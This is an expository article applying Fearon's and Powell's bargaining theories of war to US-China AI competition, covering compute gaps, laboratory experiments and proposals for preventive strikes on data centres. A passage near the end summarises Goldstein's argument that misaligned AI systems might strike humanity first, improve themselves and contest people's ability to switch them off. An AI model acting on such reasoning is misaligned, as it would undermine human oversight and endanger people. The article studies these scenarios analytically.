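# Crisis instability and commitment problems in AI arms races

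## Rivalry, crises and the puzzle of avoidable war

Crisis instability and commitment problems can each lead two states to war even though both would prefer peace. Crisis instability means that once a confrontation begins, each side gains by striking first. A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because at least one side will later have reason to break it and nothing can prevent that. Political scientists developed both ideas with armies and nuclear missiles in mind. As the United States and China have come to treat artificial intelligence as a source of national power, analysts have begun to ask whether competition over AI carries the same dangers.

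Both ideas explain why governments fight wars they could have avoided. War destroys lives and wealth without enlarging the territory or influence in dispute. The two governments could have agreed beforehand to whatever settlement the fighting produces, and kept what the war destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, set aside irrational leaders and leaders who profit from wars while others suffer the losses, and asked why governments that do weigh those losses would still fight.

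### The bargaining range

Fearon's answer starts from a simple model. Two states, A and B, dispute something of value, and A's share of it can be any number from 0 to 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B, in the same units as the stake. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. So A prefers any peaceful share above p − c_A to war, and B prefers any division that leaves A with less than p + c_B. The divisions between those limits, which both sides prefer to fighting, make up the bargaining range.

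Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and that each side would suffer losses worth 0.1 of the stake. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. The width of this range, 0.2, equals their combined losses from fighting. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.9, the range would shift to between 0.8 and 1 but remain just as wide. B would get a worse deal but would still do better to accept it than to fight, so an imbalance of power is not enough to explain a war.

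The result rests on three assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it; leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake; and the stake is divisible. The third looks the weakest, since some stakes, such as a throne, cannot be shared. Fearon replies that states can usually make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues, and that when they don't, the obstacle tends to be domestic politics. AI weakens this reply somewhat. If the first state to build a sufficiently powerful system could dominate all the others, its position would be as hard to divide as a throne. It could still offer its rivals a share of the benefits, but this would create a commitment problem, because they would have to believe that it would keep sharing once it no longer needed their consent.

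### Why bargaining fails

If a range of acceptable deals exists, governments that go to war either did not find one or did not trust it. Fearon argues that two things can explain this failure between rational states: private information combined with reasons to bluff, and the commitment problem.

Private information is whatever a government knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that its rival does not. In the example, suppose A is unsure how much B dreads war. With probability 0.6, war would do B harm worth 0.3 of the stake, and B would let A have as much as 0.9 to avoid it. With probability 0.4, the harm would be only 0.1, and B would fight any demand above 0.7. If A demands 0.7, it is certain to get it without a war. If A demands 0.9, it can expect 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The larger demand gets A more on average, so a rational A makes it and accepts a 40 per cent risk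 of war. B could announce that it will fight, but a B that dreaded war would announce the same thing in the hope of a better deal, so A learns nothing from the announcement. The explanation for war therefore needs both ignorance and the incentive to bluff, because without that incentive governments could in principle end the ignorance by talking. To be believed, B must do something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops, and such steps can bring war closer.

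Fearon finds the pattern in two historical cases. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders gave the warnings little weight because they expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight. In 1904 Russian leaders were nearly certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about the balance of forces but could not use it to win concessions. Russia had no reason to believe unsupported claims about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

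This problem could easily arise in an AI rivalry. Computing power, or compute, is among the easier things for outsiders to measure, yet estimates of it still vary widely. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, were smuggled into China through 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using its compute without some form of customer checks. An unreleased model's capabilities are even harder to judge from abroad. A state that demonstrated a cyber-attack to prove its skill might also show its rival which vulnerabilities to fix, the same difficulty Japan faced in 1904.

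A commitment problem can lead to war even when neither government is hiding information from the other. Both may agree on who would win and what each would lose by fighting, and still fight because no higher authority can enforce a bargain between them. If one state expects its rival to be far stronger in a few years, a fair division today is worth little unless the rival will still honour it then, which the rival cannot guarantee. The political scientist Robert Powell later worked out how large and fast such a shift in power must be to cause war. A large enough first-strike advantage also prevents a bargain from holding, because each side would gain by attacking without warning.

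### Races, crises and two kinds of first strike

People discussing AI and war often conflate four things that differ in how long they last and what drives them. An arms race is a peacetime competition in which rival states build up weapons or other sources of military power, partly in response to each other. It can last for decades and end without fighting. A crisis is a confrontation between governments, short of war, in which leaders see a dangerously high chance of war. The International Crisis Behavior Project, an academic database, lists 496 crises between 1918 and 2019, many of which passed without large-scale fighting.

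A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas it launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the rival is about to strike. A government that bombed a rival's half-built data centre for fear of what might be trained there in two years would be waging preventive war. If it crippled the rival's military networks because its spies reported an attack due within hours, it would be pre-empting. Hotlines and incident channels can calm a government that wrongly expects an imminent attack, but they do little to reassure one that correctly expects to be much weaker in five years. Fearon judges that preventive motives have been more common and important in practice than pre-emptive ones.

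None of this makes an arms race a sufficient cause of war. Fearon accepts that mutual insecurity may well feed arms races, but he objects that the familiar argument linking them to war leaves out bargaining. In that argument, one state arms for safety, its neighbour takes fright and arms in turn, and the spiral ends in an attack. If both governments can see where the spiral leads, they have a strong reason to settle first, and one still has to explain what stops them.

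Strategists draw a parallel distinction between crisis stability and arms-race stability. In the traditional definition, from the economist Thomas Schelling, a crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. The nuclear policy specialist James Acton defines arms-race stability as the absence of any incentive to enlarge a nuclear force out of fear that an opponent would gain by going first in a crisis. Acton sees both as the same worry on different timescales. The decision to pre-empt takes minutes or days, moving weapons into position takes months or years (as with the Soviet missiles sent to Cuba in 1962), and building up an arsenal takes years.

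More weapons do not always make a crisis more dangerous. Missile submarines add to a build-up, but they are hard for an enemy to find, so leaders who rely on them need not choose between launching at once and losing them.

"Strategic stability" is a looser term. Its narrow sense combines crisis stability with arms-race stability. More broadly, it can mean the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, or international conditions that make war in general unlikely. American officials mostly use the narrow sense, while Russian officials use all three. Chinese officials have sometimes refused to apply the term to China, arguing that stability requires at least a nuclear balance. The United States and China could therefore both endorse "strategic stability" in a joint text on AI and mean different things by it. Crisis stability and arms-race stability are easier to apply to AI, provided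 that "striking first" includes cyber-attacks and sabotage as well as missile strikes.

### What "AI arms race" covers, and where it stands

People use the phrase "AI arms race" for two competitions. One is over military uses of AI, such as software that selects targets, steers drones or breaks into computer networks. Kyle Chan testified to the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and offence. The other competition is to be first to build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Companies do most of this building, though governments increasingly treat their companies' success or failure as their own. The White House calls its AI plan "Winning the Race". Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, has argued that tighter export controls and a crackdown on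 distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

The two competitions create different dangers. Militaries are adding AI to their existing forces piece by piece, and the main worries are hidden capabilities and the speed of attack. A race to build advanced AI first could cause a large and sudden shift in power, the situation in which commitment problems are most severe.

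In late 2026 the United States is far ahead in compute and some months ahead in models. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Its November 2026 study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, found that the site had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the centre's size as 81,000 H100-equivalents and projects 141,000 in early 2028. Measured by computing power, Huawei's chip output for 2026 is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in compute higher, at roughly 16 to 1. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, that ratio comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and refers to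 training compute. The institute also expects Chinese firms to have remote access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s in foreign data centres by the end of 2027, up from about one million this year, so counting only the chips in China understates the compute it can use.

The lead in models is narrower. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and found that the gap was widening, although The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points to an independent index on which it has held roughly steady. In November, Ahmed's (2026) *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the possible lag at up to nine months. Stanford University's 2026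 AI Index instead found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. These findings conflict partly because they use different measures, and a small difference in scores can still take months to make up. The lag in months is more useful for assessing the risk of war because it indicates how long a leader would have a new capability to itself.

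Some analysts reject the word "race". In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) find that the G7 countries and their partners dominate chips and cloud computing, that China leads in energy and dominates raw materials and connected devices, and that the two sides are level in models. They argue that China, constrained by export controls, is competing "on a different axis" by concentrating on spreading cheap models that are nearly as good as the best. Chan likewise describes national programmes that aim to work AI into manufacturing, health care and government. If that is right, the United States and China are not pursuing the same goal.

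Qian takes the criticism further in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Evaluations over the past year have consistently shown China behind the US, yet fear of losing a race still drives American policy. Qian traces that fear partly to the suspicion that China has a secret advantage that the benchmarks miss. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

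These criticisms count against treating a race as a given, and against policies that assume China will match every American step. They are less reassuring about the risk of conflict, because governments act on what they believe about a rival's strength and plans. A government convinced that it is in a race for a decisive prize may behave dangerously even if its rival is mostly trying to use AI in factories. The suspicion that Qian describes is an example of the problem of private information, since Beijing could not easily dispel it by saying that it has nothing to hide.

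## Why promises fail when power is shifting

Better intelligence might ease the suspicions of secret progress that Qian found in Washington, but it would do little for two governments that already agree on which of them is rising and how fast. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell objected that formal theories of war had come to rely almost entirely on hidden information. In the standard models, a state that knew exactly what its rival would accept always preferred to concede that much rather than fight, however large the concession.

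Britain's path to war in 1939 fits these models badly. Uncertainty about Hitler's aims helps explain the early concessions. But after Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the British government grew more confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy, so learning more about its rival brought war closer. Long civil wars also fit the models badly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then each side usually has a fair idea of the other's strength.

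### What the rising side can offer

Powell assumes that neither state hides anything from the other. In the model, two states divide a benefit that renews every period, such as the revenue from a territory, and neither can commit to a future division. Either can fight at any time to lock in an expected share of all future benefits, but fighting destroys part of them. The amount each could lock in changes over time, and both can see the change coming.

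A state that is weaker now but rising can avoid a war only by giving its rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting today. It can hand over all of the current period's benefit and promise a share of later benefits. But once the rising state is stronger, it will be able to fight for a large share of those later benefits, and it will not settle for less. A promise that would leave it with less is therefore not credible, however sincerely its present leaders make it. If the current benefit and the credible part of the promise together come to less than the rival could win today, the rival attacks while it still has the advantage.

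In symbols, let each period's benefit be 1 and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state gives to the next period relative to this one. The whole stream of benefits is then worth B = 1/(1 − δ). Call the rising state 1 and the declining state 2, and write M1(t) and M2(t) for what each could lock in by fighting in period t. The most that state 1 can credibly offer is 1 + δ[B − M1(t+1)]. State 2 fights if M2(t) is larger than this, which rearranges to:

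δM1(t+1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

The left side measures how much the rising state's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each state receives what it could get by fighting. It corresponds to the width of the bargaining range in the one-shot model. War follows when the shift in power in one period exceeds the surplus that peace would preserve. A first-strike advantage can cause war through the same condition, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

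Powell also uses the argument to correct Fearon on indivisible stakes. Suppose two states contest sole control of a prize worth 1, the stronger state would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize's value. Fighting is worth 0.48 to the stronger state and 0.32 to the weaker. A lottery with the same odds would be worth 0.6 and 0.4, so both should prefer it. They can't rely on the lottery, though, because nothing would force the loser to accept the result.

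### How large the shift must be

The condition becomes simpler when the shift happens once and both states are patient. Let p be the rival's chance of winning a war today, p + D its chance from the next period onwards, and d the fraction of value that war destroys, whoever wins. A declining state that fights now can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) of each period's benefit from then on. If it waits, it can have at most everything today. Afterwards it must leave the rival (p + D)(1 − d) in every period, since the rival could get that much by fighting. To a very patient state, one period of having everything counts for almost nothing against all the periods that follow. It therefore fights if

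(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + D)(1 − d), which simplifies to D(1 − d) > d.

The left side of the simplified version is what the declining state loses by fighting later instead of now, and the right side is what war destroys. Suppose the rival's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.7 and war would destroy a fifth of the value. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 per period to the declining state. After the shift, the rival can insist on 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which leaves the declining state at most 0.44, so it attacks. If the rival's chance rose only to 0.6, waiting would leave the declining state up to 0.52 and peace would be possible.

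Dividing both sides by 1 − d shows that D must exceed a threshold of d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the value, the rival's chance of winning has to rise by more than 0.25. If war destroys half, the threshold is 1, and no shift can exceed it because a probability cannot rise by more than 1. The stronger the rival already is, the less its chance of winning can rise. A rival that already has an even chance can gain at most 0.5, so preventive war is not worthwhile if it would destroy a third or more of the value.

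A nuclear war between the United States and China would almost certainly destroy well over half of whatever they were fighting over. By this arithmetic, neither should start one to prevent the other's rise, however steep. The Cold War is at least consistent with this conclusion.

With AI, the assumption most likely to fail is that a war after the shift would be as destructive as a war today. The declining state keeps a decent share in the model partly because its rival, though stronger, would still suffer badly from fighting. Suppose instead that the shift let the rival win with certainty and with almost no losses, for example by disabling the other side's nuclear weapons. The rival could then demand nearly everything. A state with an even chance of winning a war today would prefer to fight even if the war destroyed nine-tenths of the value, because it could expect 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of the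 value from fighting and almost nothing from waiting. Gaining a decisive strategic advantage would be a shift of this kind. Analysts disagree about whether advanced AI could produce such an advantage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists several reasons for doubt, including that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

The attacker may also lose little by attacking, or expect to lose little. A government that thinks it can set back a rival's programme by sabotage without provoking a large war will set d close to zero, and then even a small expected shift in power is reason enough to act. If it has misjudged the response, it will have started a very destructive war for a reason that could justify only a minor one.

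Leaders may also weigh the costs of war differently than their countries would. In a variant of the model, Powell splits one state into two factions that cannot make binding promises to each other. If winning a war would improve the ruling faction's chance of staying in power, that faction may prefer a large share of what survives the war to a smaller share of an undamaged country. The temptation to fight grows with the likelihood of victory and the value of holding office but shrinks as war becomes more destructive, so it is more worrying for limited strikes than for nuclear war.

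Finally, peace costs nothing in the model, but real states pay for the forces that deter attack. Powell shows that patient states may fight even without a shift in power if deterring each other forever would cost more than a war. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or into some kind of dictatorship. He apparently believed deterrence would work but doubted that the country could keep paying for it. An endless AI race would add to such costs, but the total would have to become enormous to rival the cost of a nuclear war.

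### Slow shifts and concessions that add to power

Slow shifts in power can also lead to war if they persist for long enough, as Krainin showed in 2017. The condition does not capture this because it compares the surplus with the shift in only one period, but the same ceiling on credible promises can be applied over several. Suppose that a rival's chance of winning rises by 0.05 a year for ten years, from 0.4 to 0.9, and that war would destroy a fifth of the value. Each year's change is far below the threshold of 0.25. After ten years, though, the rival can insist on 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of each year's benefit. That leaves the declining state at most 0.28, while fighting today is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to it. If the declining state discounts the future by less than about 3 per cent a year, it does better to fight now, even if the rival would hand over everything for the whole decade.

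Speed still matters, because few governments plan that far ahead and because a slower shift gives them more time to build up their own strength, find allies or come to terms. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy's observation that leaders treat the speed of a rival's rise as a sign of how far it will eventually overtake them.

Some concessions themselves shift power. In the Munich crisis of 1938, the great powers bargained over Czechoslovakia, whose fate affected how well each side could fight afterwards. The Golan Heights had a similar importance in the Six Day War of 1967. Fearon showed in a 1996 model that such bargaining need not end in war, even though every concession strengthens the side that receives it and invites another demand. If small concessions produce only small changes in power, the stronger bargainer makes a series of demands,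 each of which its rival is just willing to accept rather than fight. The rival may end up giving away a great deal without ever facing a demand worth fighting over.

The result breaks down if power jumps. Control of a mountain pass can change the military balance much more than control of the ground on either side, and the state that holds the pass may fight rather than give it up, even if it would have conceded the same area elsewhere. In Fearon's version, any jump can cause a war between sufficiently patient states. Powell traces this partly to how the model counts war's losses, which makes them almost negligible to very patient states. If war instead destroys a fixed share d of the benefits, a conceding state that sets the terms keeps the surplus from peace and can accept a jump of up to d/(1 − d) without fighting. If its rival sets the terms, the rival keeps that surplus, and even a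 small jump can lead to war.

Advanced chips are a source of power in this sense. Suppose Washington and Beijing were bargaining over how many AI chips American companies may sell to China. Each shipment would add to the computing power Chinese developers use to train models, and some of those models would strengthen China's armed forces and its position in the next round of talks. Fearon's result suggests that this alone is no reason to expect a war, or to refuse every sale for fear of what might follow. The danger arises if there is a threshold, such as a quantity of compute that would allow AI systems to take over most AI research and improve rapidly. The shipment that crossed it would resemble the mountain pass. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or where it lies, and a government that suspects it is close may treat a modest sale as a decisive concession.

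Chips are also easier to bargain over than territory. They lose value as better ones appear, so a sale does not shift power permanently unless more sales follow, and the seller can refuse those. Access to chips in a foreign data centre is even easier to withdraw, although the customer may keep any models it has already trained. An agreement to rent out computing power would therefore shift the balance of power less, and less suddenly, than an agreement to deliver the same number of chips.

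### Laboratory tests

Historical cases cannot easily show whether people respond to shifting power as the theory predicts, because nobody can observe how much past leaders valued the future. Experimenters can control how much the future matters to participants. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) reports an experiment in which paid volunteers played a repeated game based on Fearon's model. One player proposed a division of a resource. The other could accept it and move on to the next period, or reject it and enter a costly lottery for the whole resource. Both players knew that the lottery odds would change and how likely the game was to continue.

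Tingley varied the probability that the game would continue. In many games, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a longer expected future encourages cooperation because players can punish one another later. Here it should discourage cooperation, since the player who is about to weaken can expect to spend longer bargaining from a poor position. Breakdowns did become more common as continuation became more likely, especially once the players had gained experience.

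Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) tested separately the two causes of conflict that Fearon had identified. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but adding private information made no significant difference when power was shifting.

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the theory and several possible remedies on students at Nanjing Audit University. The game had two stages, each with 10 tokens to divide. In each stage, a rising player proposed a division, and a declining player either accepted it or fought. A fight cost each player 5 tokens and ended the game, and the winner took all 20 tokens, including any already divided. The declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only 30 per cent in the second.

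Fighting at once was therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage and had no reason to give anything in the second, so the theory predicts an attack every time. Six other versions each changed one feature. The table shows how often declining players attacked in the first stage.

| Version | Change from the baseline | Prediction | Attacks |
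|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift | Declining player starts with a 70% chance of winning | Peace | 41.0% |
| Binding promise | Rising player must keep its announced second-stage offer | Peace | 44.3% |
| Conversation | Players exchange messages for two minutes before each round | War | 28.9% |
| Same partner | Pairs and roles stay fixed for all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
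| Costly fighting | Each player pays 9 tokens to fight | Peace | 26.8% |
| Cheap fighting | Each player pays 1 token to fight | War | 71.8% |

The differences are mostly in the direction the theory predicts, but the results show no sharp line between war and peace. Nearly half of the declining players in the baseline accepted a deal they should have refused. Some probably preferred a certain 9 or 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average, and others may have thought that 10 out of 20 was fair.

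Binding promises reduced attacks by only about 12 percentage points, partly because the rising players often promised too little. In 42.2 per cent of cases they offered fewer than the 11 tokens that the declining player could expect from fighting. Declining players attacked after 59.8 per cent of these low offers and 31.8 per cent of the adequate ones. The ability to make binding promises also didn't increase the rising players' average earnings, which were 3.6 tokens against 3.7 in the baseline, while the declining players' earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8. A rising state might therefore have less interest in making its promises binding than the theory implies.

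In an experiment by Abbink and colleagues, non-binding promises had no detectable effect. In the baseline, rising players announced what they would offer in the second stage. Declining players ignored these announcements, and were right to, because the offers that followed averaged 0.47 tokens. Open conversation, however, halved the rate of attack. The researchers say it helped players settle on an equal split, either 10 tokens at once or 5 in each stage. Accepting an opening offer of 5 tokens made sense only if the declining player trusted the other player to pay the rest. Declining players rejected that offer 66.1 per cent of the time in the baseline, but only 31.2 per cent after talking.

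When fighting was costly and the rising player offered all 10 tokens at the start, the attack rate was only 7.8 per cent, and attacks almost disappeared in later rounds. This agrees with the argument that nuclear weapons deter preventive war. The support is weak, however, because the students risked only a few yuan and the rising player could not attack. Abbink and colleagues imposed that restriction to separate the fear of later weakness from the fear of an imminent attack, but leaders in a real crisis would feel both.

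### When repeated dealings stop protecting a promise

Repetition made conflict more likely in Tingley's game but less likely when Abbink and colleagues kept the same players together, probably because the two experiments repeated different things. Abbink's pairs in Nanjing played the whole rise and decline 20 times, and the declining player regained its strength at the start of each round, so a rising player who broke a promise could expect punishment in the next round. In Tingley's game the shift was permanent, and a longer future only meant more time under the new balance. A race to build advanced AI looks more like Tingley's game, because a state that falls far behind may never regain its old position.

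States often keep promises because they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose that breaking an agreement would bring a state a single gain of 1, and that the injured side could then inflict a loss of 0.1 a year for as long as it remained strong enough to retaliate. If the injured side had a 95 per cent chance of keeping that ability from each year to the next, the expected losses would add up to 1.9, and the agreement would be worth keeping. If the chance were 80 per cent, the losses would add up to only 0.4, and the state's promise would no longer be credible.

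In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues that rapid progress in AI could shift power quickly enough to cause a war. If AI systems automated scientific research, military technology might change so quickly that one state gained effective control of the world before others could respond. Fear of retaliation would then no longer restrain that state. A state that was falling behind could foresee this and start a war before it happened. Cotton-Barratt adds that the expectation of a dangerous technology may be enough. If a state thought its rival would soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces in a first strike, it might act first.

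The argument depends on the lead being large and hard to reverse. If fast progress spread quickly to several countries, the future would be harder to predict, but each country could still punish a broken promise. Even a leader with a long head start would need its rivals' cooperation on some matters, which would give them limited leverage.

A leader's promise to share the gains would have the same weakness. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that other countries would find such an offer far more attractive than risking nuclear war, but that trust will not go far without credible commitments. Cotton-Barratt recommends sharing power as well as benefits because many people and institutions want power for its own sake. The commitment problem is a stronger reason to share power, because a state that receives only an annual payment depends on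 the payer's goodwill, while one that keeps some power of its own can respond if the payments stop.

Goldstein applies the same theory to conflict between people and future AI systems that have goals at odds with ours, can plan strategically and have roughly human-level power. Humanity would be the declining side, so it would have a motive to act before the systems grew stronger. The systems might anticipate this and strike first. Their power could rise quickly as developers used more data and computing power, or suddenly if new abilities appeared without warning or the systems began to improve themselves.

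Some of the likely disputes would be about power itself. An AI system's freedom to improve itself and people's ability to switch it off both determine who would prevail later. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement because even a limited amount shifts power. Fearon's result on gradual concessions gives some reason to doubt this, because small, predictable improvements need not make bargaining fail, though sudden ones could. Goldstein's proposal to cap increases in AI capabilities would help most if it prevented sudden improvements.

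## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI program?

Analysts in Washington already discuss attacking a rival's AI programme before it can shift the balance of power. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, urged the US government to prepare for the possibility that China will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he asks officials to study options ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyber-attacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres, including strikes before China has built AGI. He did not call for an attack now, and he wants planners to consider the risk of a general war. The idea still drew wide criticism as reckless, according to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026).

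The argument that a state would gain from such an attack has five premises:

1. Advanced AI could give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.
2. Leaders will believe this before it happens.
3. The shift will come too fast for the state that is behind to catch up.
4. An attack would stop the rival's programme and not merely delay it.
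5. The expected cost of retaliation is smaller than the cost of being overtaken.

The most detailed study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), from the research organisation RAND. It treats preventive attack as a political problem and leaves open whether advanced AI will arrive. The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, uses four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in power, how well different preventive strategies would work, what they would cost, and how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is. The five premises leave out the last variable, which matters because a government that expects to live peacefully beside a stronger rival has much less reason to attack than one that expects invasion or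 ruinous demands.

### Could AI give a decisive advantage?

The case for a decisive advantage usually rests on AI automating AI research, which could quickly turn a small lead into a very large one. IAPS takes this possibility seriously, partly because chip production and algorithms could still improve by many orders of magnitude. But it sees no threshold that a country could win by reaching a week early. If Chinese systems stayed nearly as good as American ones, the United States would be unlikely to gain the power to dominate China.

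A state would also have to turn its lead in software into military power. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), Fearon argues that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. He also expects that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Other sceptics think that spies would soon steal whatever gave the leading state its advantage.

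Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review this dispute in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* without settling it. The three risks in the title are that a rival overtakes the United States, that the race causes a war, and that people lose control of the systems they build. They say that when people speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, they are like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason not to rule the possibility out, but it gives a government little help in deciding whether to start a war, because the government is just as ignorant about the chance that the rival's system would fail to deliver any such power.

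### Would leaders believe it in time?

A shift in power can cause a preventive war only if somebody expects it. Bas and Coe (2012) conclude in *Arms Diffusion and War* that a state may therefore attack to prevent a shift that would never have happened, or do nothing shortly before a large one.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders will expect a decisive advantage from AI. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. Their scepticism may not last. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). President Trump has since said that whoever wins AI wins.

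But a politician can say such things while thinking mainly of jobs and exports. To justify an attack, leaders would have to hold more specific beliefs: that the rival is close to succeeding, that its success would leave their own country at its mercy, and that force would prevent this. Chinese leaders' beliefs matter at least as much as American ones because China is currently behind. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is bent on racing to superintelligence. That restraint would be hard to explain if Beijing expected the first superintelligence to determine the world order.

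RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on past power shifts and nuclear proliferation, suggests that not knowing what AGI will do could make the pressure to attack especially strong. But the same uncertainty could also discourage leaders from taking a great risk against a danger when they cannot judge how large or how far off it is.

### Would the shift be too fast?

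Burdette and Demelash expect less pressure to attack if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because the state that is behind would have time to catch up and would not expect to stay weaker permanently. Powell's condition for war implies that the pressure would be much greater if AI systems improved themselves rapidly and quickly changed the military balance.

Rapid AI progress also makes a preventive attack harder to carry out. A government would have to notice the rival's breakthrough, decide that the evidence was sound, choose targets and strike, all before the new systems could be used against it. With five years between the breakthrough and that point, it would have time to attack, but also to catch up or negotiate. With only two months, it might learn of the breakthrough too late. To avoid that, it would have to attack earlier, when the evidence was weaker and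 a mistake more likely.

### Would an attack stop the programme?

Data centres are large and hard to hide, and states have already attacked them. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. But destroying a data centre is easier than ending a national AI programme, because the developers may have copies of their models elsewhere and the engineers still know how they built them. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued nuclear weapons through a larger, secret programme. Rendall and colleagues therefore doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI effort with missiles or cyber-attacks.

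An attack that only delays a rival's AI program may be enough for some states, but it is worth more to a state that is ahead than to one that is well behind. A state about to build advanced AI might think that setting its rival back by a year would secure its lead. A state that is well behind would have to overtake its rival during the delay, while also fighting a war or preparing for retaliation.

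Governments can reduce the value of an attack by making their AI infrastructure harder to destroy. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that progress does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a similar policy, inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. This policy would take years to carry out, and a rival that saw its chance to attack disappearing might be more tempted to strike before the work was finished.

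### Would it be worth the risk of nuclear war?

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, such as running a data centre. But they add that leaders might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

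The Cuban missile crisis supports only part of this. President Kennedy ran a serious risk of nuclear war, but he chose a naval blockade over an air strike and then made a deal. The crisis is evidence that a government will run great risks to resist a shift in power against it, but will also look for an option short of attack.

Suppose leaders think a rival has a 30 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage if they don't attack, and that an attack would have a 40 per cent chance of preventing this. Attacking then reduces the chance of domination by 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 percentage points. If leaders consider nuclear war as bad as domination and ignore every other drawback of attacking, they should attack only if the chance of causing a nuclear war is below 12 per cent. If they consider nuclear war twice as bad, the limit falls to 6 per cent. Few advisers could assure leaders that missile strikes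 on Chinese or American soil would carry a risk that low.

Leaders are more willing to attack if they think war will come anyway, and on worse terms, because they don't see themselves as giving up peace. In Bas and Coe's model, the incentive to fight now grows with the likelihood of a future war. A dispute that already makes war seem likely could therefore matter more than any development in AI research. Taiwan is the obvious place for such a dispute because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

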